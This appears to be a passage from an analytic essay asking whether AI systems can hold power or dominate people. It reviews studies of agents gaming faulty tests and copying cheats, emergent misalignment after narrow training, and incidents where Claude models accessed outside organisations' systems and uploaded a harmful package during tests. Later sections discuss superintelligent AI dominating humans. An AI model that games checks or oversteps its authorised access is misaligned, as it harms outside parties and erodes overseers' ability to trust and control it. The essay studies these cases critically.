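### Cheating that spreads between agents

The correlation in the averaging example came from the copies' shared training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that correlation can also arise while agents work together. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 AI agents each received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

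When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking a cheat as rejected did not always stop others from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

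Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating among the remaining 191 rose over four rounds from 11% to 30%, or about 57 agents. If each had cheated independently at the rate of agents working alone, about 13 would have cheated, and hardly ever more than 25. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

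The cheating had a common direction because every cheat aimed to pass the faulty test. Whether it persists is less clear. In one experiment, agents received a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

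A passing test is a plausible proxy for correct code, and Vaid's results suggest that circumstances affect how strongly a model relies on it. He offers two explanations for why cheating spread, that acceptance may work as permission and that the record supplies a working method. Both probably play a part, since agents copied an accepted cheat much more often than an identical rejected one, but many copied the rejected one too. Neither explanation requires the agents to share an aim. When a cheating agent recommended its cheat in the team chat, the others cheated no more than before (53 of 84, compared with 54 of 84). Vaid did not test whether agents would look for another way to cheat if the first stopped working, so the study can't show whether they were pursuing a goal.

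Not all models show this effect. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But if models do copy each other, a developer who tests agents one at a time will underestimate how correlated their mistakes are in use. A fault in a single check can then spread through the work of many agents if they can see what the check accepted.

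### Emergent misalignment

Better candidates for an emergent goal come from experiments in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, and some said that AI should enslave humans.

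The broad misbehaviour did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something from the context as well. It may have learned to act as an assistant that would secretly harm a user.

Later work suggests that the change is broad but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found that the training changed the model's internal activity in moderately to highly similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated test questions. This is evidence of a common direction of change inside the model, but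 such a change could occur without the model acquiring an aim.

Reward hacking can have a similar effect. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that misalignment rose on all six of their evaluations when a model learned to hack its coding tasks. The increase began around when the model was hacking more than 2% of its attempts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this with openly available models. Those models consistently learned to hack, and some evaluations showed severe misalignment, but misalignment rates were not consistent or high across all evaluations.

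The results vary more between evaluations than one might expect if these models had a single stable aim. A loose set of bad tendencies fits the results at least as well as a single aim does. The results meet the first condition for an emergent goal and partly meet the second. The decisive evidence would be a model that kept working towards one outcome after researchers had blocked its usual way of getting there, and answers to separate questions cannot provide that evidence.

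### Do language models have preferences?

Other researchers look for aims in a model's choices. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, and reported in 2025 that the larger the model, the better its answers fitted a single ranking. Larger models seldom chose A over B and B over C but then C over A. The researchers took this as evidence that value systems emerge as models grow.

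Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell disputed that kind of inference the same year in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that models' answers to survey-style questions were unstable when the presentation changed. A question that forces a choice can also make indifference look like a preference.

The disagreement is partly about what a preference is. Larger models seem to have preferences to a greater degree if a preference is a pattern in answers, at least under a fixed way of asking, but the evidence is weaker if a preference has to survive rewording. An emergent goal requires more than either, because the system must act on it. A language model could produce a consistent ranking by predicting what a typical writer would choose, and never act to bring about the outcome it ranks first. It could also pursue an aim that no questionnaire mentioned.

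### Claude models in outside systems

Four incidents at Anthropic in 2026 provide evidence of how models behave over long sequences of actions. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, which it discovered by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A later search of about 481 million records of model activity found no other incidents as serious, apart from a fourth that Anthropic had found in August. In each test, the model had to retrieve a piece of hidden information from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. It was not told which systems were off limits.

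In an assessment published in September, Anthropic found that the models recklessly continued their tasks when this could cause harm, and that their reasoning was biased towards the view that their surroundings were simulated. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and the research organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently. The findings also do not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions.

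In July Anthropic had explained the first three incidents more simply, saying the models apparently believed their targets were part of the simulation. That would make the incidents errors. Anthropic later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its investigators re-ran the models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw, and the three models they studied closely behaved differently.

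Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. It attacked the same target in all four runs, a small example of copies sharing a mistake. When the investigators added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its conduct looks mostly like an error about permission, made worse by its failure to check.

An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but in most of the re-runs it carried on with the attack. A single run can be a poor guide to a model's tendencies, since the original run alone would suggest an honest mistake.

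Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository, is the hardest case to classify. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence that the system was real made little difference to its actions, even when it acknowledged that real harm was more likely, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to judge that the system was real. A simple factual mistake should have weakened as the evidence improved, but this one seems to have depended on the task the model was trying to finish.

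Mythos 5 also found ways around obstacles by trying new approaches when earlier ones failed. Such behavior is evidence of an emergent goal only if nobody gave the system the goal it is pursuing. Here the testers, acting as the principal, had set the goal, and the divergence was in the means the model would use to reach it.

A learned proxy could explain this. If training rewarded models for completing tasks and seldom penalised them for overstepping unstated limits, they might have learned to aim for completion, whether or not they stayed within those limits. Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and did not find a definitive one. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as they went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward it. Adding more alignment training reduced it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026)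 proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and such measurements might eventually show whether the proxy explanation is right.

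## Whether power requires intentions or preferences

Whether a system holds power can depend on why it diverges only if power depends on what the power-holder wants. Some philosophers and political scientists think power requires intentions, others think a preference for one outcome over another is enough, and a few think it requires neither. Most of these scholars use "agent" only for someone or something that acts on intentions, though "intentional agent" is less ambiguous.

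### Power as intended effects

Bertrand Russell defined power in 1938 as the production of intended effects, and later writers such as Dennis Wrong and John Searle also tied it to intention. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) discusses an example in which a man takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar, and a thief sees it and robs him. The man helped cause the robbery, but he exercised no power over the thief. So causing something is not enough for power, and intention is an obvious candidate for what is missing.

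In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert examines Rainer Forst's recent account. Forst defines power as the capacity to get others to think or do what they otherwise wouldn't, by influencing what they take to be good reasons. The result must be what the power-holder intended, not a side effect. Gilabert objects that this leaves out physical force. A dictator who locks up a dissident has power over him, though a cell wall doesn't work by giving him reasons. Refusing someone benefits is more like walling him in than threatening him, because the claimant doesn't get the money whatever he thinks.

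Gilabert's own definition is broader. An agent has power over an outcome to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. This covers force, power over things and power over oneself, but not social structures or anything else that lacks intentional agency. Water can dissolve sugar, but it has no power in this sense. An AI system that decides claims determines outcomes, so whether it has power depends on whether it does so voluntarily. Gilabert allows that the power-holder's choices and intentions may be unconscious, which leaves open how much of a will an agent needs to have power.

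Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reject any link between power and intention. Officials routinely apply procedures without foreseeing the consequences, and investors make decisions that put strangers out of work. If power covered only intended effects, an investor could reduce her power by choosing not to find out what her investments do.

### Favourable attitudes and unused capacities

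White (1971), in *Power and Intention*, concluded that a person who exercises power normally needs only a favourable attitude to the effects, which is weaker than an intention. White thought that the debate exaggerated how much people reason before they act. One of White's examples is a prime minister who cannot predict what her decisions will lead to. In Abizadeh's retelling, she may act from habit or from a sense of duty to procedure, and so intend none of the consequences. It would be absurd to conclude that her office gives her no power over them. White chose the word "favourable" because it is so general, but concluded that this generality makes a precise analysis of power impossible.

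The philosopher Peter Morriss developed another approach, which treats power as a capacity that someone can have without using it. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian marriage law gave him over his wife. Abizadeh points out that Mill had this power even if he refused to exercise it, because he could have got his way if he had wanted to. He also couldn't give it up unless the law changed.

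Morriss also asked what people need a concept of power for, and found three purposes. The practical purpose is to know who can bring about what, as when the CIA needs to know whom to bribe, an example from the political theorist Brian Barry. The moral purpose is to assign responsibility, and the evaluative purpose is to judge how far a society leaves its citizens subject to the power of others or able to meet their own needs. A claimant at the benefits office might want to know whom to persuade, whom to blame and whether the arrangement is acceptable, and the answers may involve different parties.

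### Can structures have power?

In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes agree that power doesn't require intention but disagree about whether it requires an agent. Lukes argues that it does, because the powerful are the people or organisations we can hold responsible for significant outcomes, including outcomes they didn't intend or merely failed to prevent. In his view they must also have been able to act otherwise, since someone who had no choice only transmits the constraints of a structure. Hayward replies that structures, such as laws and institutions, can also be sources of power.

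Hayward and Lukes's main example is housing in older American cities. From the start of its mortgage programme until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on close to a third of new US housing, and less than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans. Hayward and Lukes agree that the officials who ran the programme had power. By 2008 no federal agency discriminated this way, but the pattern continued as homeowners protected the value of their houses and suburbs spent local taxes on local residents. Hayward still counts this as power, because people made these constraints and could remove them. Lukes calls this part of the explanation structural, and speaks of power only where identifiable actors could make a significant difference.

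Lukes and Hayward each worry that the other's view might give people excuses. Lukes notes that after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, senior defence officials cited constitutional limits on sending troops, while a sheriff in Michigan sent help without waiting for a formal request. Hayward fears that if there is power only where someone is to blame, people will feel no duty to change harmful arrangements that are nobody's fault.

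The paper's title comes from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver sent to knock down his house. The driver replies that the bank gave the order, that the bank takes its orders from the East, and that there may be nobody to shoot.

A wrongly refused claimant could have a similar conversation with the benefits office. Lukes would look for the managers who chose to check only 2% of decisions and could have chosen otherwise. Hayward could treat a shared error that affects people with several jobs as a source of power even if nobody is at fault, much like a zoning law. On that view, the idea that nobody holds the power over unchecked claims has a clear meaning, but the AI system is no more a power-holder than a zoning law is.

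### Abizadeh's three tests

Abizadeh offers a more precise version of White's favourable attitude. He starts from the idea that power is the capacity to obtain what one might want, and proposes three tests:

- The welcome test has two forms. In hindsight, the power-holder must have favoured the outcome. Looking ahead, the outcome must be one that would come about if the power-holder were to favour it.
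- Under the intentional action test, the outcome must come about by way of the power-holder's intentional actions.
- Under the linkage test, the power-holder's favouring the outcome must help to explain the intention behind those actions.

An exercise of what Abizadeh calls agential power has to pass all three tests. The man with the wallet fails the welcome test because he didn't favour the robbery. An undercover police officer who shows a wallet to catch a known mugger passes all three. Before the robbery, the man had the same power as the officer to get himself robbed, but he didn't exercise it.

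The linkage test does not require the power-holder to intend the outcome. Abizadeh imagines a film mogul who coerces women into sex, with two results he doesn't intend. People on set start deferring to his artistic judgement, and he eventually goes to prison. The mogul exercised power in producing the deference because he favoured it, and this preference was part of the general wish to subordinate women that led him to act. He also caused his own imprisonment, but that was not an exercise of his power because he didn't favour it.

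People who don't care about particular results can pass the linkage test in another way. Abizadeh describes a senior civil servant who cares only about following the correct procedure, and a tyrant who cares only about obeying his religious adviser. Although neither favours any particular effect on the people below them, both favour acting as they do and having their actions take effect, so they favour a package that includes the consequences, even ones they regret.

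This solution depends on the civil servant wanting her decisions to take effect. Suppose she would be just as content if nobody carried them out. She would then no longer favour the package, but her refusals would still leave people without money. Lukes could say that she still holds power, because she could have decided otherwise. Abizadeh would have to deny this or find some other preference to attribute to her.

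### Power without action

Abizadeh's most unusual claim is that people can use power without doing anything. A mafia godfather's henchmen know his objectives so well that they carry out his wishes unasked. When a police officer starts to build a case against him, they kill the officer before the godfather has heard of the threat. The godfather took no intentional action, but he got what he would have wanted because of who he is. Abizadeh calls this elicitory power, and it has to pass only the welcome test, in both its forms.

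One objection is that the henchmen are responding to the godfather's ability to punish them, which is ordinary agential power. Abizadeh answers with variants of the case in which the godfather can't punish anyone but still gets his way. The henchmen of a powerless figurehead may serve him because they need someone to coordinate around, and because rival gangs would destroy them if he fell. The henchmen of a bedridden old man may serve him because they can no longer imagine doing anything else.

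Another objection is that such people are lucky rather than powerful. Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. Someone who gets his way 80% of the time without trying and 85% if he tries has a lot of luck but little decisiveness. The political scientist Keith Dowding says capitalists enjoy "systematic luck". Lukes and Haglund reply that this explains nothing, since a benefit that a social arrangement reliably produces isn't a matter of chance.

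For Abizadeh, the difference is whether the outcomes would change if the person's preferences did. All the outcomes in the table are welcome.

| Welcome outcome | Would it change if the person wanted something else? | Does the person bring it about by acting? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An undercover officer gets a mugger to rob him | Yes | Yes | Agential power |
| Henchmen kill for a godfather unasked | Yes | No | Elicitory power |
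| A government keeps taxes low for fear that businesses will leave, which suits an owner who cannot move | Yes, if other owners' wants change too | No | Elicitory power |
| A neighbour happens to splash water on someone's dry garden | No | No | Luck |
| An existing system supplies clean water | No | No | Lasting benefit |

The business owner is the hardest case to accept. If he alone came to prefer higher taxes and better schools, policy wouldn't change. Abizadeh answers that owners in the same position tend to want the same things, so policy correlates with this owner's preferences even though it doesn't respond to them. But one could equally say that the mobile owners have the power and he benefits from resembling them.

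### Preferences without self-interest

None of these tests requires the power-holder to gain anything. Someone who favours one outcome over another has a preference, even if neither outcome affects them. Self-interest requires a personal stake, such as income, ease or survival.

Suppose an official at the benefits office decides 50 claims on her last day before emigrating. She has received her final salary, knows none of the claimants and will never hear about an appeal. She wants only to apply the rules correctly. Each claimant's income still depends on her judgement, so it would be strange to say that she has no power over them because she has no stake in the decisions.

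Lukes and Haglund similarly point out that when a judge sentences a defendant or declares a company bankrupt, the judge's personal wants are supposed to be irrelevant. People comply because they accept the rules that give judges their authority. Lukes and Haglund still connect power loosely to interests, since power usually serves the powerful and it would be odd to call people powerful if they always lost. But a system without interests cannot lose in that sense, so this connection doesn't rule out its having power.

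According to the instrument argument, an AI system holds no power because it has no interests. The case of the departing official shows that this conclusion needs a further premise, that the system has no preferences either. A defender might answer that she could have slacked, even though she didn't. But that ability came from her being able to favour different outcomes, whether or not she stood to gain from them.

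### The tests at the benefits office

In variant A, where the errors are scattered, the system misreads a date and refuses someone who qualifies. If it favours anything, it favours a correct decision, so the refusal fails the welcome test. Like the man with the wallet, the system has caused an outcome without exercising power.

An error by the system is not evidence that it has power, but it doesn't rule power out. A human official who misreads a date still exercises power when she refuses the claim, because she favours deciding claims and having her decisions count, and the mistaken refusal is one of those decisions.

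If the system's emergent goal in variant C counts as a preference, the decisions that serve it pass the welcome test in hindsight. The lack of checks helps the system pass the test's forward-looking form, because whatever it favoured in the 9,800 unreviewed cases would take effect. The system also passes the linkage test, since it makes these decisions because they serve its goal. It is less clear that its outputs are intentional actions. Elicitory power doesn't require such actions, but Abizadeh thinks only intentional agents can have it, so appealing to it doesn't settle whether the system has power.

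Variant B is the hardest to judge. The system relies on a learned proxy and approves claims that resemble quickly closed files. Its decisions would change if its training had given it a different tendency, but that is also true of much simpler devices. A room's temperature changes with the thermostat's setting, but nobody thinks the thermostat holds power over the people in the room. The welcome test requires the decisions to vary with something that counts as favouring an outcome.

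Abizadeh treats preferences as overall evaluations that respond to reasons, which suggests a way to test whether the system's tendency is a preference. Someone who prefers vanilla sorbet to chocolate because of the taste may choose chocolate after learning of a moral reason to avoid vanilla. Similarly, the office could tell the system that having three part-time jobs is no evidence against a claim. If the system keeps refusing such claims because its tendency operates regardless of what it reads, the tendency looks more like a reflex than a preference. If the system takes the point into account and decides differently, it looks more like an official with a mistaken policy.

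Oddly, this makes the system that is easier to correct the better candidate for holding power. It also affects variant C, since a goal that operated regardless of reasons would be more like a compulsion than a preference. But a system might also consider a reason and reject it, as people do.

Suppose welfare advisers notice what the system approves and help their clients tidy up their files. The system then receives tidier files without doing anything, much as the godfather receives services. But tending to approve tidy files is not the same as wanting more of them. A system with the emergent goal of closing files quickly would be a better candidate for elicitory power, because the advisers' work would serve that goal. Even then, it would have this power only if the advisers' behaviour would change if its goal did.

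### Does a system have to care about anything?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical test for whether something has goals. People take the "intentional stance" towards a thing when they explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. Such views are called interpretationist.

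List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* applies the test to both companies and AI systems. An intentional agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. List argues that if economists cannot explain what a company does without attributing goals to it, that is a provisional reason to believe it really has them. A random collection of pedestrians doesn't qualify, because attributing goals to it explains nothing. List says some of the more limited AI systems may be best viewed as advanced tools.

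The two home-help systems that reduced appeals differ on this test. A list of the features that the proxy-following system responds to predicts its awards, and the claim that it wants fewer appeals adds nothing to the prediction. No such list would have predicted the other system's obscure letters after the cap on awards, but attributing to it the goal of keeping appeals low would at least have suggested that it would look for another way to do so. An interpretationist therefore has good reason to attribute a goal to the second system and little reason to attribute one to the first.

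Many people find it hard to accept that whether a system has goals could depend on how useful it is for someone else to attribute them. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) suggests treating the success of an explanation that attributes goals as evidence that the system has them, rather than as what having them consists in. He also argues that a system has free will, in a modest sense, if the best explanation of its behaviour attributes intentional agency, alternative courses of action and control over its actions to it. If he is right, an AI system could meet Lukes's condition that the powerful must be able to act otherwise, even if its software is deterministic.

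Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions or preferences. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even a model's novel text can inherit its meaning from human writing, as a photocopy does, but they also raise cases that are hard to explain this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that such models cannot plausibly have the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider evidence from internal representations as well as from dispositions to act. The evidence that current models have stable preferences is also mixed.

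Critics of interpretationism can reply that a system must care about something in order to have goals. A chess program works around obstacles to reach checkmate, but winning doesn't matter to it. Keith Farnsworth raised a related objection in 2017, writing that the main obstacle to free will in current robots is that they are not "Kantian wholes", things whose parts exist for and by means of the whole. A living organism is a Kantian whole. It must keep itself alive, so some outcomes are good or bad for it.

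This reply could rescue the instrument argument. If only something with a stake of its own can have preferences, then a system without interests has no preferences and cannot pass the welcome test. The departing official would not be a counterexample, because she is a living person who cares about many things, even though she gains nothing from these decisions.

Group agents are a problem for the reply. Suppose a panel of three hears benefit appeals. Its rules require it to vote on each of three conditions separately and to approve the claim if a majority finds each condition met, even if a different majority does so each time.

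| | Lives in the area | Has a disability | Has a low income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Panel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve |

The panel approves a claim that all its members would have refused. It has no feelings and no body to maintain, but people readily say that such panels have power. A critic can answer that the members care about the procedure and have agreed to abide by it. This is a good answer for the panel, but not for variant C, where the system pursues a goal that nobody chose or agreed to.

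The critic would have to say that the system in variant C has no real goal, even though it keeps finding new ways to reach the same result. Perhaps that is right for assigning blame, since it makes little sense to resent something that cares about nothing. It is less convincing for Morriss's practical purpose, because a claimant or manager who wants to predict what will happen after the next change of procedure needs to know what result the system is steering towards, whether or not it cares about that result.

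### When the law might treat a system's conduct as intentional

Courts must decide questions of intent without settling what minds are. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law uses intent mainly to decide when consequences should follow and who should bear them. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations of crimes by attributing employees' states of mind to the corporation.

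Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative and chooses its own means
- whether it keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- whether its makers or users deploy it in a high-risk setting or among vulnerable people

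To test persistence, the researchers asked an AI agent to build a web server with a log-in system, then introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different objective. It succeeded more often when all four types of fault occurred together than when the faults were mild, apparently because it abandoned its first approach and tried another, sometimes in a different programming language. This is evidence that the agent pursued its objective flexibly, but not that it had an emergent goal, since the researchers had set the objective, as the testers of Mythos 5 had.

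The factors also mix evidence about the system with reasons for making it easier to hold people liable. A system is no more purposeful because nobody can explain it or because it serves vulnerable people. At the benefits office, these considerations could lead a court to treat variant B's refusals as intentional even if the system favours nothing. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would avoid the question by treating AI programs as risky agents without intentions. The law could deal with such agents by holding the people responsible for them to a standard of reasonable conduct.

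Gervais and Nay would not hold the system itself liable. They compare their approach to employers' liability for their employees, and cite *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which a US appeals court treated an algorithm's selection of videos as the platform's own expressive conduct. A court that followed them could find that the benefits system had intentionally refused a claim and still order only the office or the vendor to pay. That finding of intent would be weak evidence that the system held power, because the court would have attributed the intent to decide which people should be liable for the refusal.

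## Whether something without a will can dominate

Domination is power that the people subject to it do not control. Many philosophers who study it think people can object to such power even if nobody ever uses it against them. For example, a benefits claimant might complain that a system sets her income and that she could do nothing if it decided badly, even if it has always treated her well. People usually make this complaint about a person or an organisation, and philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense when made about something without a will.

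### The kindly master

The idea of domination goes back to the Roman contrast between a free citizen and a slave. A slave with a kind or lazy master may do as she likes for years without interference. She is still unfree, because she acts by her master's permission, which he could withdraw whenever he wanted.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defends neo-republicanism, the modern version of this idea. On his account, an agent dominates someone in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. It interferes by removing an option, replacing it (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An employer who could fire staff for their political views dominates them in this respect even if he lets everyone speak freely at election time.

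Neo-republicans call such power arbitrary, meaning unchecked, even when someone uses it wisely and predictably. They disagree about what counts as an adequate check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit holds that the people subject to a power must control it, whereas Frank Lovett argued in his earlier work that publicly known and reliably enforced rules are enough. Lovett imagined a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The other groups have no say in the rules, but they now know what to expect and don't have to curry favour. Lovett thought this reduced domination even if the rules remained oppressive.

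Anything that dominates people has power over them, but it is possible to have power over people without dominating them. The basketball coach from the earlier example has power over the players, but would not dominate them if they could contest decisions and replace the coach.

### The argument for automation

Sparks and Jayaram use this theory to argue that governments should automate more decisions:

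1. Only an agent can dominate, and it does so by having the capacity to interfere in people's choices intentionally and arbitrarily.
2. Officials who apply the law have discretion, which leaves people subject to their uncontrolled wills.
3. Automated systems are not agents and have neither wills nor intentions, so they cannot dominate.
4. An automated system follows its rules without leaving room for discretion.
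5. Therefore, replacing officials' discretion with automation reduces domination.

The second premise is stricter than Pettit's own view. As Sparks and Jayaram summarise it, he accepts official discretion if people can contest decisions and have good reason to trust the officials, and if citizens have equal influence over the laws, which must rest on reasons that everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply with an example in which citizens democratically adopt a rule that allows police officers to search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". The phrase is vague, so the authorities will often defer to the officer, and a person stopped in the street still depends on that officer's judgement. Unlike an officer, an automated system has no moods and doesn't expect deference.

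If the argument is sound, the benefits office reduced domination when it installed its system, even if the system makes as many mistakes as the caseworkers did. The first, third and fourth premises are open to challenge.

### Whether a learning system removes discretion

The fourth premise is plausible for a red-light camera, which applies a rule that every driver knows. But Sparks and Jayaram also mean their argument to cover machine-learning systems that detect fraud. The entitlement rules at the benefits office don't settle how to interpret evidence such as two addresses on one form. A caseworker used to decide that. The office wrote no new rule when it installed the system, so the system now has the same discretion, and training has shaped how the system uses it.

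The system can treat like cases alike, which one could offer in its defence. A trained model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so if the weights stay fixed and the software adds no randomness, identical files always get identical decisions. But Sparks and Jayaram also value predictability, which they say requires a sufficiently transparent system. A claimant with three part-time jobs may be unable to find out in advance how the system will decide her case. She would know more about her position under Lovett's ruling group, whose privileges are written down.

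People may also defer to such a system, as the welfare advisers did when they helped clients tidy their files. This is less humiliating than flattering a clerk, but claimants still have to guess what will get a favourable decision. So the argument works well for published rules that a machine applies mechanically, but much less well for rules that a machine has learned and nobody can state.

### Whose will the system carries out

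Another objection is that an automated system merely carries out the will of the people who set it up. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then, people are better off under general decisions made in advance than when an official decides each case. They also think a system can avoid carrying out its creators' private will if the people's representatives adopt the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and those decisions depend only on factors that everyone can accept.

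They acknowledge that an appeal to a human official brings discretion back, and say this may be a reason to automate appeals as well. That would be risky at the benefits office, because an appeals system built on the same model would probably make the same errors.

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, are more pessimistic about automation in ride-hailing and food delivery, where an app can set a worker's tasks, routes, deadlines and pay. They define algorithmic domination as subjection to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, at least in part. "Directly" means that the algorithm can give people instructions without a person interpreting them or deciding anything. Suppose an app starts sending less work to drivers who refuse a trip. It has replaced the option of refusing with the option of refusing and getting less work,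 which on this account is interference, even for a driver who goes on refusing.

Muldoon and Raekstad argue that bosses dominate their workers through the computer, though the workers may feel that the computer itself governs them. The owners and managers share beliefs and intentions and act as a single group agent. The software increases their power by letting a handful of managers oversee thousands of drivers and intervene in details that no human supervisor could follow. Muldoon and Raekstad don't think using algorithms has to involve domination, since a worker-owned co-operative could potentially use them without dominating anyone. But they allow that impersonal automated systems might dominate people in other cases.

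This analysis fits the benefits office as long as the office can change what the system does. If managers can tell the vendor to treat more claims as suspicious, and neither voters nor claimants can stop them, the managers have an uncontrolled power that the system makes easier to use. But the analysis doesn't fully explain why the system in variant B refuses people with several jobs. Nobody at the office or the vendor wanted those refusals, so they don't carry out anyone's will. The managers are responsible for leaving the fault in place if they could remove it, but if they couldn't, it is harder to say that they dominate claimants through the system.

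### Whether an AI system can be an agent

The third premise depends on what an agent is. On Pettit's definition, which resembles List's, a system is an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Some agents, such as a local council trying to reduce dangers to the public, make new plans as situations arise. Others, such as the lifeguards the council hires, have a ready plan for each of a limited number of situations. Either kind can dominate; the lifeguards would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

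This definition doesn't mention feelings or a personal stake, so the system in variant C meets it. A system that reliably pursues the goal the office gave it might also qualify, because the definition doesn't require the agent to have chosen its own goal. The system in variant B is again a weaker candidate. It has a response ready for each kind of file, much as the lifeguards have their plans, but those plans serve a goal and the system's responses may not.

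Pettit adds that a dominator must be aware of its power. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, gives the example of a park visitor who doesn't know there is a gun in his bag. He cannot choose to use the gun, so on Pettit's account he dominates nobody. Similarly, the benefits system may not represent whether anyone checks its decisions. A system that tracks oversight, as the model in the chart-drawing experiment seemed to, is closer to meeting the condition.

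Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", which they consider remote from their concerns. They mention it when discussing why people feel uneasy about being sentenced by a machine. People can blame and resent a human official who judges them, which gives them some influence over how the official treats them. They can criticise an ordinary automated system, but it makes little sense to resent it, and its designers may say that they couldn't have foreseen the decision. So automation can take away this influence even if it removes a dominating will.

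The philosopher Robert Sparrow considers a much more powerful agent, a superintelligent AI that is friendly to humans. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) presents his argument that we should want to be free, and that freedom requires that nothing dominate us. Such an AI would dominate us, as a kind owner dominates a pet, because it could interfere in our choices without our control. Asking for our views before acting would not change this, because the ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and Sparrow doubts that humans could overthrow a superintelligence.

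Luck objects that Sparrow's reasoning implies we should not want God to exist, because even a perfectly good God could interfere in our choices and we couldn't overthrow him. Anyone who would welcome such a God must reject one of Sparrow's premises. A committed republican could accept the conclusion, so the comparison doesn't refute Sparrow. It does show how much he asks people to give up for freedom, since they would have to reject even a ruler who never harmed them.

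Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent system that has a limited role in government and tries to fulfil its mandate. Human institutions have the legal right to override it, but Rost concludes that it would still dominate people if they lacked the practical ability to do so. The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform institutions or replace officials, but neither would close the gap in ability that causes the domination here.

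### Domination without a dominator

Some philosophers reject the first premise, that only an agent can dominate. Gädeke begins with a mugger who points a gun at someone in a park. Pettit thinks the mugger dominates his victim. But if the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger seems to dominate everyone in the park he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he threatens, domination seems to require actual interference, but the case of the kindly master shows that it doesn't.

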